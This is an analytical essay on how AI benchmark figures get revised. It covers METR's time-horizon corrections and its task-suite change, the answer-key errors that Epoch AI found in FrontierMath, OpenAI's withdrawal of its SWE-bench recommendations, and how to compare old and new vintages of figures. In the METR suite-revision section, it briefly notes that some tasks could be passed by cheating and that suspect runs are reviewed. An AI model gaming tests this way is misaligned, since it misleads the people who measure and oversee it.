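The corrected estimate of 12 hours still depends on choices that METR could reasonably have made differently. Barry tested many alternatives on Opus 4.6, whose estimate is the most sensitive to these choices because the model solves so much of the task suite.

| Version of the calculation | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| First published, with the penalty | about 14 h 30 min |
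| Corrected | 11 h 59 min |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | about 9 h |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The 9-hour figure is the strangest, because it comes from improving the model's record. When Barry counted every failure on a task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell by a quarter, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. Such failures are almost impossible under a steep curve, so they make the fitted curve flatter, which raises the 50% horizon just as the penalty did.

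Barry compared curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest, and checking how well it predicted the omitted results. A logistic curve with a single slope shared by all models predicted them best. His noise-adjusted figure implies an estimate of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6 with that curve, 30% below the corrected value. The choice between two defensible curves therefore changes the estimate more than the mistake did. METR's figure was still 12 hours in April. Switching to the shared slope would be a re-estimation, since fitting a separate slope for each model was not an error. METR would have had to revise every point on the chart for the second time in about a month.

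The private-task figure tests for a different problem, which is that a company could have trained its model, deliberately or not, on the roughly 15% of METR's tasks that are public. For most models, removing the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by only 5 to 10%, but for Opus 4.6 it lowers the horizon by 40%. Almost all of that drop comes from a few machine-learning tasks in a set called RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 had succeeded 0% to 50% of the time on four of them, while Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. Becker similarly told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change the 14.5-hour figure to 8 or 20 hours.

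Barry worries most about noise in the human times. He estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the longest listed times are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the strongest models' horizons. To estimate the effect, he added noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a dataset with no noise. This cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, though he could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction. A simpler check, capping every task at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%.

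Barry correctly concludes that reasonable choices generally keep the estimate inside the confidence interval, but the interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so few choices would move the estimate outside it. The direction of the changes is more informative, because nearly every alternative he tried lowered the 12-hour estimate, even though the interval extends much further above 12 hours than below it. Combining two of the alternatives lowers the estimate almost to the bottom of the interval.

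### Checks from outside METR

METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so others have been able to redo the calculation. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, refitted the results of 26 models on all 228 tasks. They confirmed Barry's finding about the shared slope, which beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

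They then dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The best-fitting curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks of that length are about equally hard for AI. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

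Changing the shape of the curve affects a different part of the series than the penalty does. The horizons of GPT-4-era models change most, and some of the new values fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are almost the same. The older models' values depend on the curve's shape in a way that METR's intervals did not cover, even though those values had looked the most settled, with plenty of tasks on either side of each model's limit.

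Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability on the tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these ability scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own time-horizon estimates do. METR's chart may therefore measure ability well even if the times on its axis are slightly wrong.

METR treats the average times humans take to complete its tasks as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in those times, which widened the confidence intervals on models' horizons by 14%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

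Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, presumably because those who finish tend to be faster than those who give up. An increase of that size would put Opus 4.6 back above 14.5 hours. Barry's adjustment for noise, the other main doubt about the human times, lowers the horizons instead, and nobody has yet combined the two. The post appeared on 29 November, and its author says that AI wrote practically all of the code, so the code needs checking before anyone relies on the exact percentages.

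### The trend survives better than the dots

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth either. Doubling times depend on the ratios between horizons, so an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not affect them.

The penalty was not that kind of error. It raised the newest models and lowered the oldest, which made growth look faster than it was. Even so, the effect over a long period was small. Lee gives GPT-4, from March 2023, a horizon of 4 minutes, and Cotra gives Opus 4.5, released two and a half months before Opus 4.6, about five hours. Holding those two values fixed, which is a simplification, the growth from each of them to Opus 4.6 implies these doubling times:

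| Horizon used for Opus 4.6 | Doubling time since GPT-4 | Doubling time since Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5 hours (first published) | 4.5 months | 1.6 months |
| 12 hours (corrected) | 4.7 months | 2.0 months |
| 7.2 hours (private tasks only) | 5.2 months | 4.8 months |

Halving the last model's horizon lengthens the doubling time measured over three years by less than a month, but it eliminates the sharp acceleration measured over ten weeks. METR's chart is therefore good evidence for the long-run pace of progress but poor evidence for any claim based on its last one or two data points, including the claim that progress sped up in February 2026.

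A stable doubling time also describes only the past. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to the data. The curves fit about equally well and agreed about past models, but they disagreed strongly about future ones. According to the post's title, METR's 80% horizons are also off by an order of magnitude, far more than the factor of two that Barry found for Opus 4.6.

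If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, their times would understate the length of those tasks, and even the long-run growth rate would be higher than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

### When a small error needs a notice

The mistake changed Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon by two and a half hours, within an uncertainty interval of 6 to 98 hours. METR's David Rein had already said on Twitter that the measurement was extremely noisy and that METR really meant it. One could argue that an error so far inside the stated uncertainty hardly needs announcing, and that announcing every small fix will teach readers to ignore the announcements.

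But an interval only shows that the true value may be higher or lower. The penalty raised the estimates for all the strongest models and lowered them for the weakest, and readers could have used this information once METR had it. Anyone who had argued from the chart that growth was speeding up had a specific reason to recheck that argument, which they could not have learned from the width of the interval.

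People also copy the point estimate, and some of their conclusions depend on it. The 20th percentile of Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 was about 15 hours. Opus 4.6 had nearly reached that by February according to the original estimate of 14.5 hours, but it was still about a third of a doubling short according to the corrected estimate of 12 hours. Readers can also end up comparing old values with new ones. If the next model had scored 13 hours, a reader comparing it with the 14.5 in a February article would have seen a decline instead of an improvement.

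A reasonable rule is to give every mistake a dated entry, however small, and to include numbers whenever the change would show at the precision people quote. Journalists quoted Opus 4.6's time horizon to the nearest half hour, so a change of two and a half hours would need numbers, while a change of four minutes would not. METR had already recalculated every model, so including them would have taken little extra work. It could have added one sentence on 3 March saying that recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20% (Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12), earlier models' changed less, and most 80% horizons rose.

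## What happens to published scores when a test turns out to be faulty?

METR could fix its mistake by rerunning its own code on results it already had. An error in the test itself is harder to fix, because someone has to find the bad questions, work out the right answers and often run the models again. Epoch AI did this with FrontierMath in the spring of 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. OpenAI had similar trouble with two coding tests that year and abandoned both.

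In FrontierMath, a model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a computer gives the model one point if that answer matches the stored one and zero if it doesn't. If the stored answer has a wrong sign, every model that solves the problem correctly scores zero on it.

### From 1 in 20 to 42%

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), published when Epoch launched the test, reported that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem. Second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems, which the paper compared to the error rate of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled images. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) put the original estimate of the error rate at 7% and known uncorrected errors at 2%, and used 10% as a cautious figure.

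Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that staff testing GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026 found more errors, in two of the hardest problems. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch regraded the answers it already had. The other had a faulty statement, so Epoch reran it, but only for models that had scored above 10%. Epoch also fixed a public sample problem whose wording didn't match what its author intended. Several models had correctly answered the problem as written.

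An AI-assisted review then led to Epoch's notice of 11 May about a third of the problems, and Epoch released the corrected version on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives the number of problems corrected and removed:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the old version | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
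| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in the new version | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The total is 147 of the 350 problems, which is more than a third (about 117). The two counts may not cover the same thing, since Epoch AI referred to "fatal errors" in May and to "small but critical errors" in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) on the day of the release.

### Why the first estimate was so low

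If 42% of the problems were already faulty in 2024, the second reviewers caught only about one faulty problem in eight. The true rate may have been different then, because Epoch had not yet added Tier 4. But a reviewer could plausibly miss most of the errors, because these problems take specialists hours or days, and a reviewer who finds the author's solution convincing may never redo the calculation.

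The errors also seem to have been small. *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, an essay by the newsletter writer abvx, lists lost signs, off-by-one results, and correct ideas that someone copied wrongly into the checking code. The essay gives no source for this list, or for its claim that GPT-5.5 reportedly found many of the errors. Both are plausible. A strong model can attempt every problem from scratch, and people can then check the problems where it repeatedly gets an answer different from the stored one.

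Epoch counted the errors its reviewers found, which is a lower bound on the total. It could have estimated the rest by having two reviewers check the same problems independently. Suppose each reviewer finds five errors and only one error is on both lists. Each has caught one-fifth of the errors the other found, which suggests that each catches about a fifth of all the errors. The true total is then probably closer to 25 than to the nine they found between them.

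The low estimate also affected Epoch AI's conclusions about what models could solve. In October 2025 it pooled every run it had and found that models had solved 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once. It guessed that further attempts would raise this to at most 70%, allowed 10% for faulty problems, and concluded that the remaining 20% were likely out of reach for the models of the time. With errors in 43% of the problems in those tiers, faulty problems could account for all of the 30% that it expected to remain unsolved.

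In June 2026, *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, said that Epoch considered the 42% error rate comparable to ImageNet's. Epoch had made that comparison about the earlier estimate of 5%.

### How the scores moved

Epoch AI reports that scores rose for every model and the rankings stayed similar. The table shows Tier 4 scores for four systems, with the number of solved problems that each percentage implies. The old private set had 48 problems and the new one has 41, though GPT-5.5's new score is consistent with a total of 40, not 41.

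| System | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% (6 of 48) | 19.5% (8 of 41) |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% (17 of 48) | 72.5% (29 of 40) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.6% (19 of 48) | 78.0% (32 of 41) |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% (23 of 48) | 75.6% (31 of 41) |

GPT-5 Pro's old score comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Its new score and GPT-5.5 Pro's old one come from *FrontierMath Tier 4* by LLM Reference, a site that collects results. The other scores come from Digital Applied, which took the new ones from a secondary leaderboard. Test conditions varied. In the old runs, GPT-5 Pro used the web app with search, and Google's system had no limit on computing.

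The corrections raised some models' scores much more than others. GPT-5 Pro gained about 7 points and GPT-5.5 gained 37, presumably because correcting an answer key only helps a model that can do the mathematics. The table therefore doesn't support the suggestion by Digital Applied, which found the stable rankings reassuring, that the errors had affected all models proportionally. GPT-5.5 Pro was 27 points ahead of GPT-5 Pro on the old version and is 58 points ahead on the new one. The faulty test had hidden more than half of the difference between two models released about six months apart, which is the kind of difference people use a benchmark to see. The order also changed slightly, with GPT-5.5 Pro overtaking Google's system by a single problem.

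The correction probably doesn't explain all of the increase. GPT-5.5 Pro solved 13 more problems, but Epoch corrected only 12 in Tier 4, and removing a problem can't add a right answer. At least one of the 13 must have come from a new attempt or from different test conditions. GPT-5.5 gained 12, so the correction could explain its whole rise only if the model had failed all 12 faulty problems before and solved all 12 afterwards. That would be surprising, because it had solved at most 17 of the roughly 29 error-free private problems. Google's system gained eight, which is much easier to explain by the correction alone.

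Epoch could have separated the two effects by regrading the old answers wherever only the stored answer had changed, as it did for one problem in January. Instead, it reran models. In posts copied in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch announced new scores for "a selection of notable models", with Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's Pro models to follow. The old series covers about 100 models and settings in Tiers 1–3, so many of the old scores may never get corrected versions.

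The old version is still online under the title "v1, old", with its changelog intact, and the new page links to it. Epoch therefore kept more of the record public than METR did in March. But the old page's text has no warning that 42% of the problems contained errors, and outsiders can't check the corrections because all but 12 of the problems are private.

### The month between the warning and the new scores

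For 32 days after Epoch announced that its test was seriously faulty, it had no better scores to offer. The interim notice was short and mostly good. It was dated, gave Epoch's view that most of the flags were valid, and set out a plan for human review before any new scores. If Epoch had waited until June to say anything, people would have compared new models on the test without knowing that Epoch no longer trusted it.

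Epoch's main omission was guidance on the existing scores. It probably knew which way corrections would move them, because an error in the stored answer usually causes a right answer to be marked wrong. It could have said that scores were likely too low, that strong models were likely to gain most, and that nobody should quote a score as the share of problems a model can solve.

Epoch could also have published provisional scores. It already had the models' graded answers and a list of flagged problems, so it could have left out the flagged ones without running the models again. If that had removed a third of the private Tier 4 problems, GPT-5.5's 17 right answers would have been out of 32, for a score of up to 53%. That is still well short of 72.5%, but much closer than 35%. But an AI reviewer may flag problems simply because it can't solve them, and dropping those would inflate every model's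 score, so the provisional scores would have needed a label saying so.

Epoch also seems to have kept adding scores from the old version. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), which republishes the data, includes Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, and its last two dates are 19 and 28 May. If those are the two models' release dates, Epoch scored both on the old test after its own warning. Adding new scores lets readers compare them roughly with old ones, but it also suggests that the test is still reliable.

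Old scores should stay on display during such a month, with the warning beside each one. Removing them wouldn't remove copies elsewhere, and people who had cited a score would lose the page that explains what it was. Those copies can stay out of date even after a correction. When Our World in Data refreshed its data on 19 August, more than two months after the correction, its description still covered the 350-problem version and didn't mention any errors. LLM Reference ranks GPT-5.5 Pro eleventh by its old score of 39.6%, in a table made up almost entirely of new scores. Its new score would put it joint seventh.

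Some journalists didn't mention the correction. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* put "(v2)" after Fable 5's 88% but didn't explain that Epoch had just corrected the test. It then contrasted the 88% with a score below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5, without saying which version of the test that score came from.

### OpenAI's two withdrawals

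SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real problem report from an open-source software project and runs tests on the model's fix. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after software developers screened the tasks. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published an audit, stopped using the benchmark and said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. Those tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the benchmark, so a perfect programmer might score no more than about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training.

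The audit's 59.4% applies only to tasks that models often failed, which is where overly strict tests would turn up. The audit gives no error rate for the other 362 tasks, whose tests could be so lenient that they accept bad solutions. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass, which suggests that this happens, though maintainers may also reject code for its style. The 16% is therefore a minimum. A reviewer who looks for errors in FrontierMath by checking where models disagree with the stored answer would likewise miss faulty problems that models get "right" by a wrong method.

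In February OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement. In July it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation, so anyone who had followed it had to change tests twice in five months.

No outside group has checked either audit. OpenAI has an interest in the results, because its models compete on these benchmarks and a company could use an audit to discredit a test on which a rival leads. SWE-bench Verified's tasks are public, so others can at least check the claim that its tests reject correct solutions. Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed" on 3 September, more than six months after OpenAI stopped using it. The rating is a warning from an organization that publishes scores on the benchmark but doesn't maintain it.

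### Repair, warning label or withdrawal

The right response to a faulty test depends on more than the share of broken questions. It was reasonable for Epoch to repair a test with errors in 42% of its problems and for OpenAI to withdraw its support from one where it thought about 30% were broken.

Repair makes sense if someone can fix or remove the faulty questions and the models haven't already learned the answers. FrontierMath met both conditions reasonably well. Epoch runs the test and could ask mathematicians to review it. The problems are unpublished, although OpenAI has access to many of them. SWE-bench Verified did not meet the second condition. OpenAI could have rewritten 82 sets of tests, but models had already been trained on tasks from the benchmark, so repaired scores would still have reflected memorization as well as skill. SWE-bench Pro belongs to another company, Scale AI, so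 OpenAI could withdraw its recommendation of the test but could not repair it.

A repaired test should also be hard enough to remain useful, and FrontierMath does less well by this standard. Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 on the day Epoch released the new version. According to LLM Reference, Epoch's run of GPT-6 Astra, which reached 97.6%, began on 30 August, and a run of GPT-6.1 Sol that began on 29 September reached 100%. The repaired test could separate the best models for about 11 weeks. The repair was still worth doing. Without it, people would have read Astra's result as a sudden leap from the spring's scores in the 30s and 40s, because wrong answers in the key had hidden much of the improvement, which had already happened by April.

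A warning label is useful when a publisher knows that a fault exists but not how large it is. It also suits organizations like Our World in Data that display someone else's test and can't repair it. A label should give the likely direction of the error and name a use that is still safe. In May, for example, readers could safely have used FrontierMath scores to say that one model was far ahead of another, but not that GPT-5 Pro had beaten Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. GPT-5 Pro led by a single problem, and Epoch had called that lead statistically insignificant even before anyone knew about the errors.

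Withdrawing a test is the right choice when no use of it is safe or when nobody will repair it. But withdrawal leaves no replacement for the scores people have already quoted. On SWE-bench Verified, overly strict tests would make those scores too low, and exposure to the problems in training would make them too high. A publisher that withdraws a test should at least say whether it thinks the quoted scores are too high or too low overall. AI benchmarks have no equivalent of journals' formal rules for withdrawing papers.

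Some changes need none of these measures, only a dated line giving the old and new scores and the reason for the change. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published a paper on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve. The best AI score in it was 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the April revision the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The difference is tiny on a scale from 0 to 100, and either score means that AI could hardly play the games. But the leading model changed, and so does any claim about growth. A later score of 30% would be 81 times the first figure and 60 times the second.

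Epoch AI's next benchmark has no stored answers, which were the weakest part of FrontierMath because they could be wrong. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes 68 problems for which a model must write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A problem's translation into Lean can still be wrong, and Epoch had AI translate 18 of the 68. Epoch warned at launch that errors may exist.

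## How can old and new figures be compared after a method changes?

Figures in a series can stop being comparable even when nobody has made a mistake. If METR changes its test tasks between one model and the next, part of the difference between the two models' figures comes from the change in tasks.

### From Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1

METR made such a change on 29 January 2026, when it replaced its first suite of tasks, Time Horizon 1.0, with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15. It also revised 53 of the tasks it kept, changing the task itself in 27 cases, the estimate of how long a human needs in 13, and both in 13. The other 102 tasks, fewer than half of the new suite, stayed the same.

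The revision was partly a correction, but most of it was re-estimation. Some of these changes fixed faults, such as scoring errors and tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The added tasks, however, passed METR's quality checks only after it published the original suite. METR also switched the software that runs the models from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

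| | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Models measured | 33 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with interval | 289 min (110 to 1,268) | 320 min (170 to 729) |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old values for the oldest models |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

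Adding more long tasks narrowed the intervals for the strongest models. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times.

METR reported that the new horizons generally lie within the old confidence intervals, but this is a lenient test. Those intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, while the new suite kept 155 of the old 170, so the new estimates should be closer to the old ones than the intervals require. Even so, the estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

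Changing the tasks also shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 21%. This was a larger change than in ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, which changed the human times but kept the same tasks, so the growth rate is more sensitive to which tasks METR picks than to how it times them. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

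### Why one conversion factor is not enough

The usual way to join two series is to splice them. Someone takes a case measured both ways, divides the new value by the old, and multiplies the rest of the old series by that factor. A splice works if the new method changes every value by the same proportion. METR's did not:

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
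| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 1.07 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 1.17 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 1.11 |

METR left Claude Sonnet 4.5 out of the January re-estimation, so a new-suite value has to be estimated from its old horizon of 122 minutes. Multiplying that by Opus 4.5's factor gives 135 minutes, and using GPT-5's gives 189. The geometric mean of the five recent models' factors is 1.23, which gives 150. An honest spliced estimate would be "about two and a half hours, perhaps between two and a quarter and just over three".

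When METR checked its software by running Sonnet 4.5 in Inspect on only the old tasks, the model's time horizon rose by a third, to 164 minutes. GPT-4o's fell by a third in the same check. Opus 4.5's 11% rise on the new suite is much smaller than either change, so it could be chance.

Growth between individual models is even harder to compare between suites. On the old suite, Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times that of GPT-5, which was released about three and a half months earlier. That implies a doubling time of 3.3 months. On the new suite the ratio is only 1.5, and the doubling time is 6 months. The new suite therefore makes this step look slower, even though it makes the trend since 2023 look faster. Combining GPT-5's value from an old article with Opus 4.5's from the new chart would give a doubling time of 2.9 months, which is shorter than on either suite.

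METR joined the two series without applying a conversion factor. It had not re-run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so its trend since 2019 uses their old values, followed by the new values for later models. Lee gives GPT-3.5 a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4's horizon on the old suite was 5.4 minutes, about 11 times as long. The joined series uses GPT-4's new value of 3.5 minutes, which reduces the ratio to 7.

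Joining the two series at that version of GPT-4 would put GPT-3.5 at about 19 seconds and restore the ratio of 11. It would also lower the estimates for GPT-2 and GPT-3, making the trend steeper. METR's joined series has the same 196-day doubling time as the old one, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because at least part of the agreement comes from how METR joined the data. METR labeled the trend a hybrid and noted that the points now fit a straight line slightly less well.

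### A faster trend, or a shorter window?

According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the most relevant news in the January release was that METR's estimates of AI progress had "gotten a lot faster". The post put growth at about 10 times a year, up from METR's earlier figure of about 3.3 times.

The two rates cover different periods: the lower one is for 2019 to 2025, and the higher one is mainly for models released since 2024. Over that shorter period, the old suite gave a doubling time of 109 days, or about tenfold growth a year, so a reader could have reached "10x" without any new tasks. The new suite gave 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year, though METR fitted the two trends to slightly different sets of models. The post's author considered whether METR's choice of tasks explained the result, and found a similar speedup in early 2024 in an index from Epoch AI.

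Forecasts also depend more on the choice of period than on the choice of suite. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, extended its trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and forecast a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from Opus 4.5 and using growth since 2024, the date is June 2027 on the old suite and February 2027 on the new one, a difference of four months. Using growth since 2019, both suites give the summer of 2028, more than a year later.

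### What re-running old models buys

METR could separate the effects of the new tasks and the new software only because it ran some models on both the old and new versions. It tested o3 with every combination of tasks and software. On the old tasks, switching to the new software lowered o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78. On the new tasks, the horizon was 116 minutes with one program and 119 with the other. The new tasks therefore account for most of o3's rise, and the software made little consistent difference. Without the repeated runs, nobody could have ruled out that GPT-5 gained 55% because it worked better with Inspect.

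This takes a lot of work. Testing 14 models on 228 tasks, with six attempts at each task, requires about 19,000 runs. People then review the runs that look like cheating. METR says that evaluating a model typically takes at least one to two weeks.

Some old models also become impossible to run. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others and the oldest would have needed substantially different software. It also reasonably skipped models that had been far behind the best of their time, since they would hardly affect the trend. METR tested an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks just before OpenAI retired them, using the old software. Any group planning a new test should likewise run old models on it before they are retired, and should choose models of widely different ability, since the conversion factor can be below 1 for weak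 models and above 1 for strong ones.

When a model is no longer available, its saved results can still help. METR could recalculate GPT-3.5's horizon from the 102 unchanged tasks and the 13 where only the human time changed, because neither group needs a new run. Most of the missing long tasks wouldn't matter, since GPT-3.5 would almost certainly fail a task that takes a person eight hours. The difference in software would remain, but the recalculated horizon would be better evidence than a factor taken from another model.

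Converting from another measure is a weaker substitute. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so a model ten points below another would have a quarter of the other's horizon. Such a conversion may be good enough to fill a gap between measured models if the converted figure is labeled on the chart. It is much riskier beyond the longest tasks in the suite, where the two conversions for Claude Mythos Preview differ by more than a factor of two.

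If none of this is possible, the old values should stay on their own line in the chart, even if the break looks ugly, because joining the lines would show growth that nobody measured.

### The November 2026 suite

In its winter progress report, METR (2026) already called Time Horizon 1.1's expanded task suite nearly saturated. On 20 November, under ten months after the January release, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a further updated suite. According to Newsroom America, the new suite adds tasks that take humans far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones.

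Faisal relayed a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is longer than the 89 days in January's release and much shorter than the original paper's seven months. These differences can't safely be read as a slowdown or a speedup without knowing which years the 3.6 months covers and how the older models score on the new tasks. Newsroom America's account also gives no intervals or number of tasks.

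The open-ended tasks change the scoring method as well as the difficulty. METR staff judged the AI-designed evaluations against a bar for quality, a step that could not be automated. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Readers can interpret that change without converting any figures if METR judged both generations by the same standard. But the ratings cannot be converted into minutes, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

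METR will probably run out of long enough tasks again soon. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about sevenfold in ten months, which is enough to outgrow a suite whose longest tasks are only a few times longer than the best model's horizon.

### An index that changes every time

Epoch AI avoids this kind of break in its Epoch Capabilities Index by re-estimating every model's score whenever it adds data. The index addresses the problem that no single test can track progress for long, since a bad model and a terrible one both score 0% on a hard test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains this problem and presents a framework for combining many tests.

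It gives each model a capability and each test a difficulty and a slope. A logistic curve then predicts the model's score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the predictions match the real scores as closely as possible. Models that have taken both an easy test and a hard one link the two tests, much as GPT-5 links METR's suites, but the index uses all such links at once.

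A model's value can change even when nobody has tested it again, because the estimated difficulty of a test it took can change. Suppose a model has taken one test and performed 2 points above that test's difficulty. Results from two other models each put the difficulty at 140, so the first model gets 142. Then Epoch adds a third model, whose results suggest a difficulty of 141.5. If the three estimates count equally, the difficulty becomes 140.5 and the first model's value rises to 142.5.

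OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in one edition of the index and 142.7 in a later one. By the five-point rule, that 0.4-point difference corresponds to about 6% of a time horizon, which is small compared with GPT-5's 55%. Even so, comparing o1's score from the earlier edition with a newer model's score from the later one would distort the comparison. Scores within one edition are comparable because they all come from the same calculation.

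Re-estimating the index takes Epoch little work, since it only has to rerun a calculation on scores it already has, but it means that no index score is ever final. A horizon measured on METR's Time Horizon 1.0 suite can stay fixed permanently, though over time there are fewer new results to compare it with.

### Keeping the old versions

Economists have dealt with comparing old and new figures for decades. The US government publishes its first estimate of a quarter's economic output about a month after the quarter ends, revises it over the next two months, and revises it again in later years. The series as it stood on a given date is called a vintage. The Federal Reserve Banks of Philadelphia and St. Louis keep archives of vintages, so researchers can look up the figures that were available to a forecaster or central banker on a particular day.

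METR's series is short enough to show the idea in a small table, with one column for each vintage:

| Model | End of 2025 | Late February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | about 3 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | about 5 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not yet released | about 14 h 30 min | 11 h 59 min |

The last two columns both show Time Horizon 1.1, before and after METR fixed its regularization mistake in March. Citations therefore need the date as well as the version number to identify which set of figures they use.

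Someone who collects each model's figure from the news when it first appears mixes values from different columns. The first values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, six months apart, give a doubling time of 2.3 months, while the April column gives about 3 months.

Old vintages also let readers judge past arguments fairly. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, a gain of 49%. On the new suite, the gain is 77%. A commenter cited GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the fastest curve in *AI 2027*, which reached four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 now looks like a bigger step than it did then, but the commenter's doubts held up, since Opus 4.5's 80% horizon that November was only 27 minutes.

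### Which version should settle a forecast?

Imagine two questions that a forecasting site might have asked in the autumn of 2025 about the best model METR would measure by the end of the year:

| Question | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Will its 50% horizon exceed five hours? | No (289 minutes) | Yes (320 minutes) |
| Will its 50% horizon be at least twice GPT-5's? | Yes (2.1 times) | No (1.5 times) |

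That model was Opus 4.5. A forecaster who answered yes to the first question and no to the second was wrong on both in December but right on both at the end of January, although neither the model nor the forecast had changed. "According to METR" is therefore too vague to settle such a question. The question has to specify the suite and the date for reading the chart.

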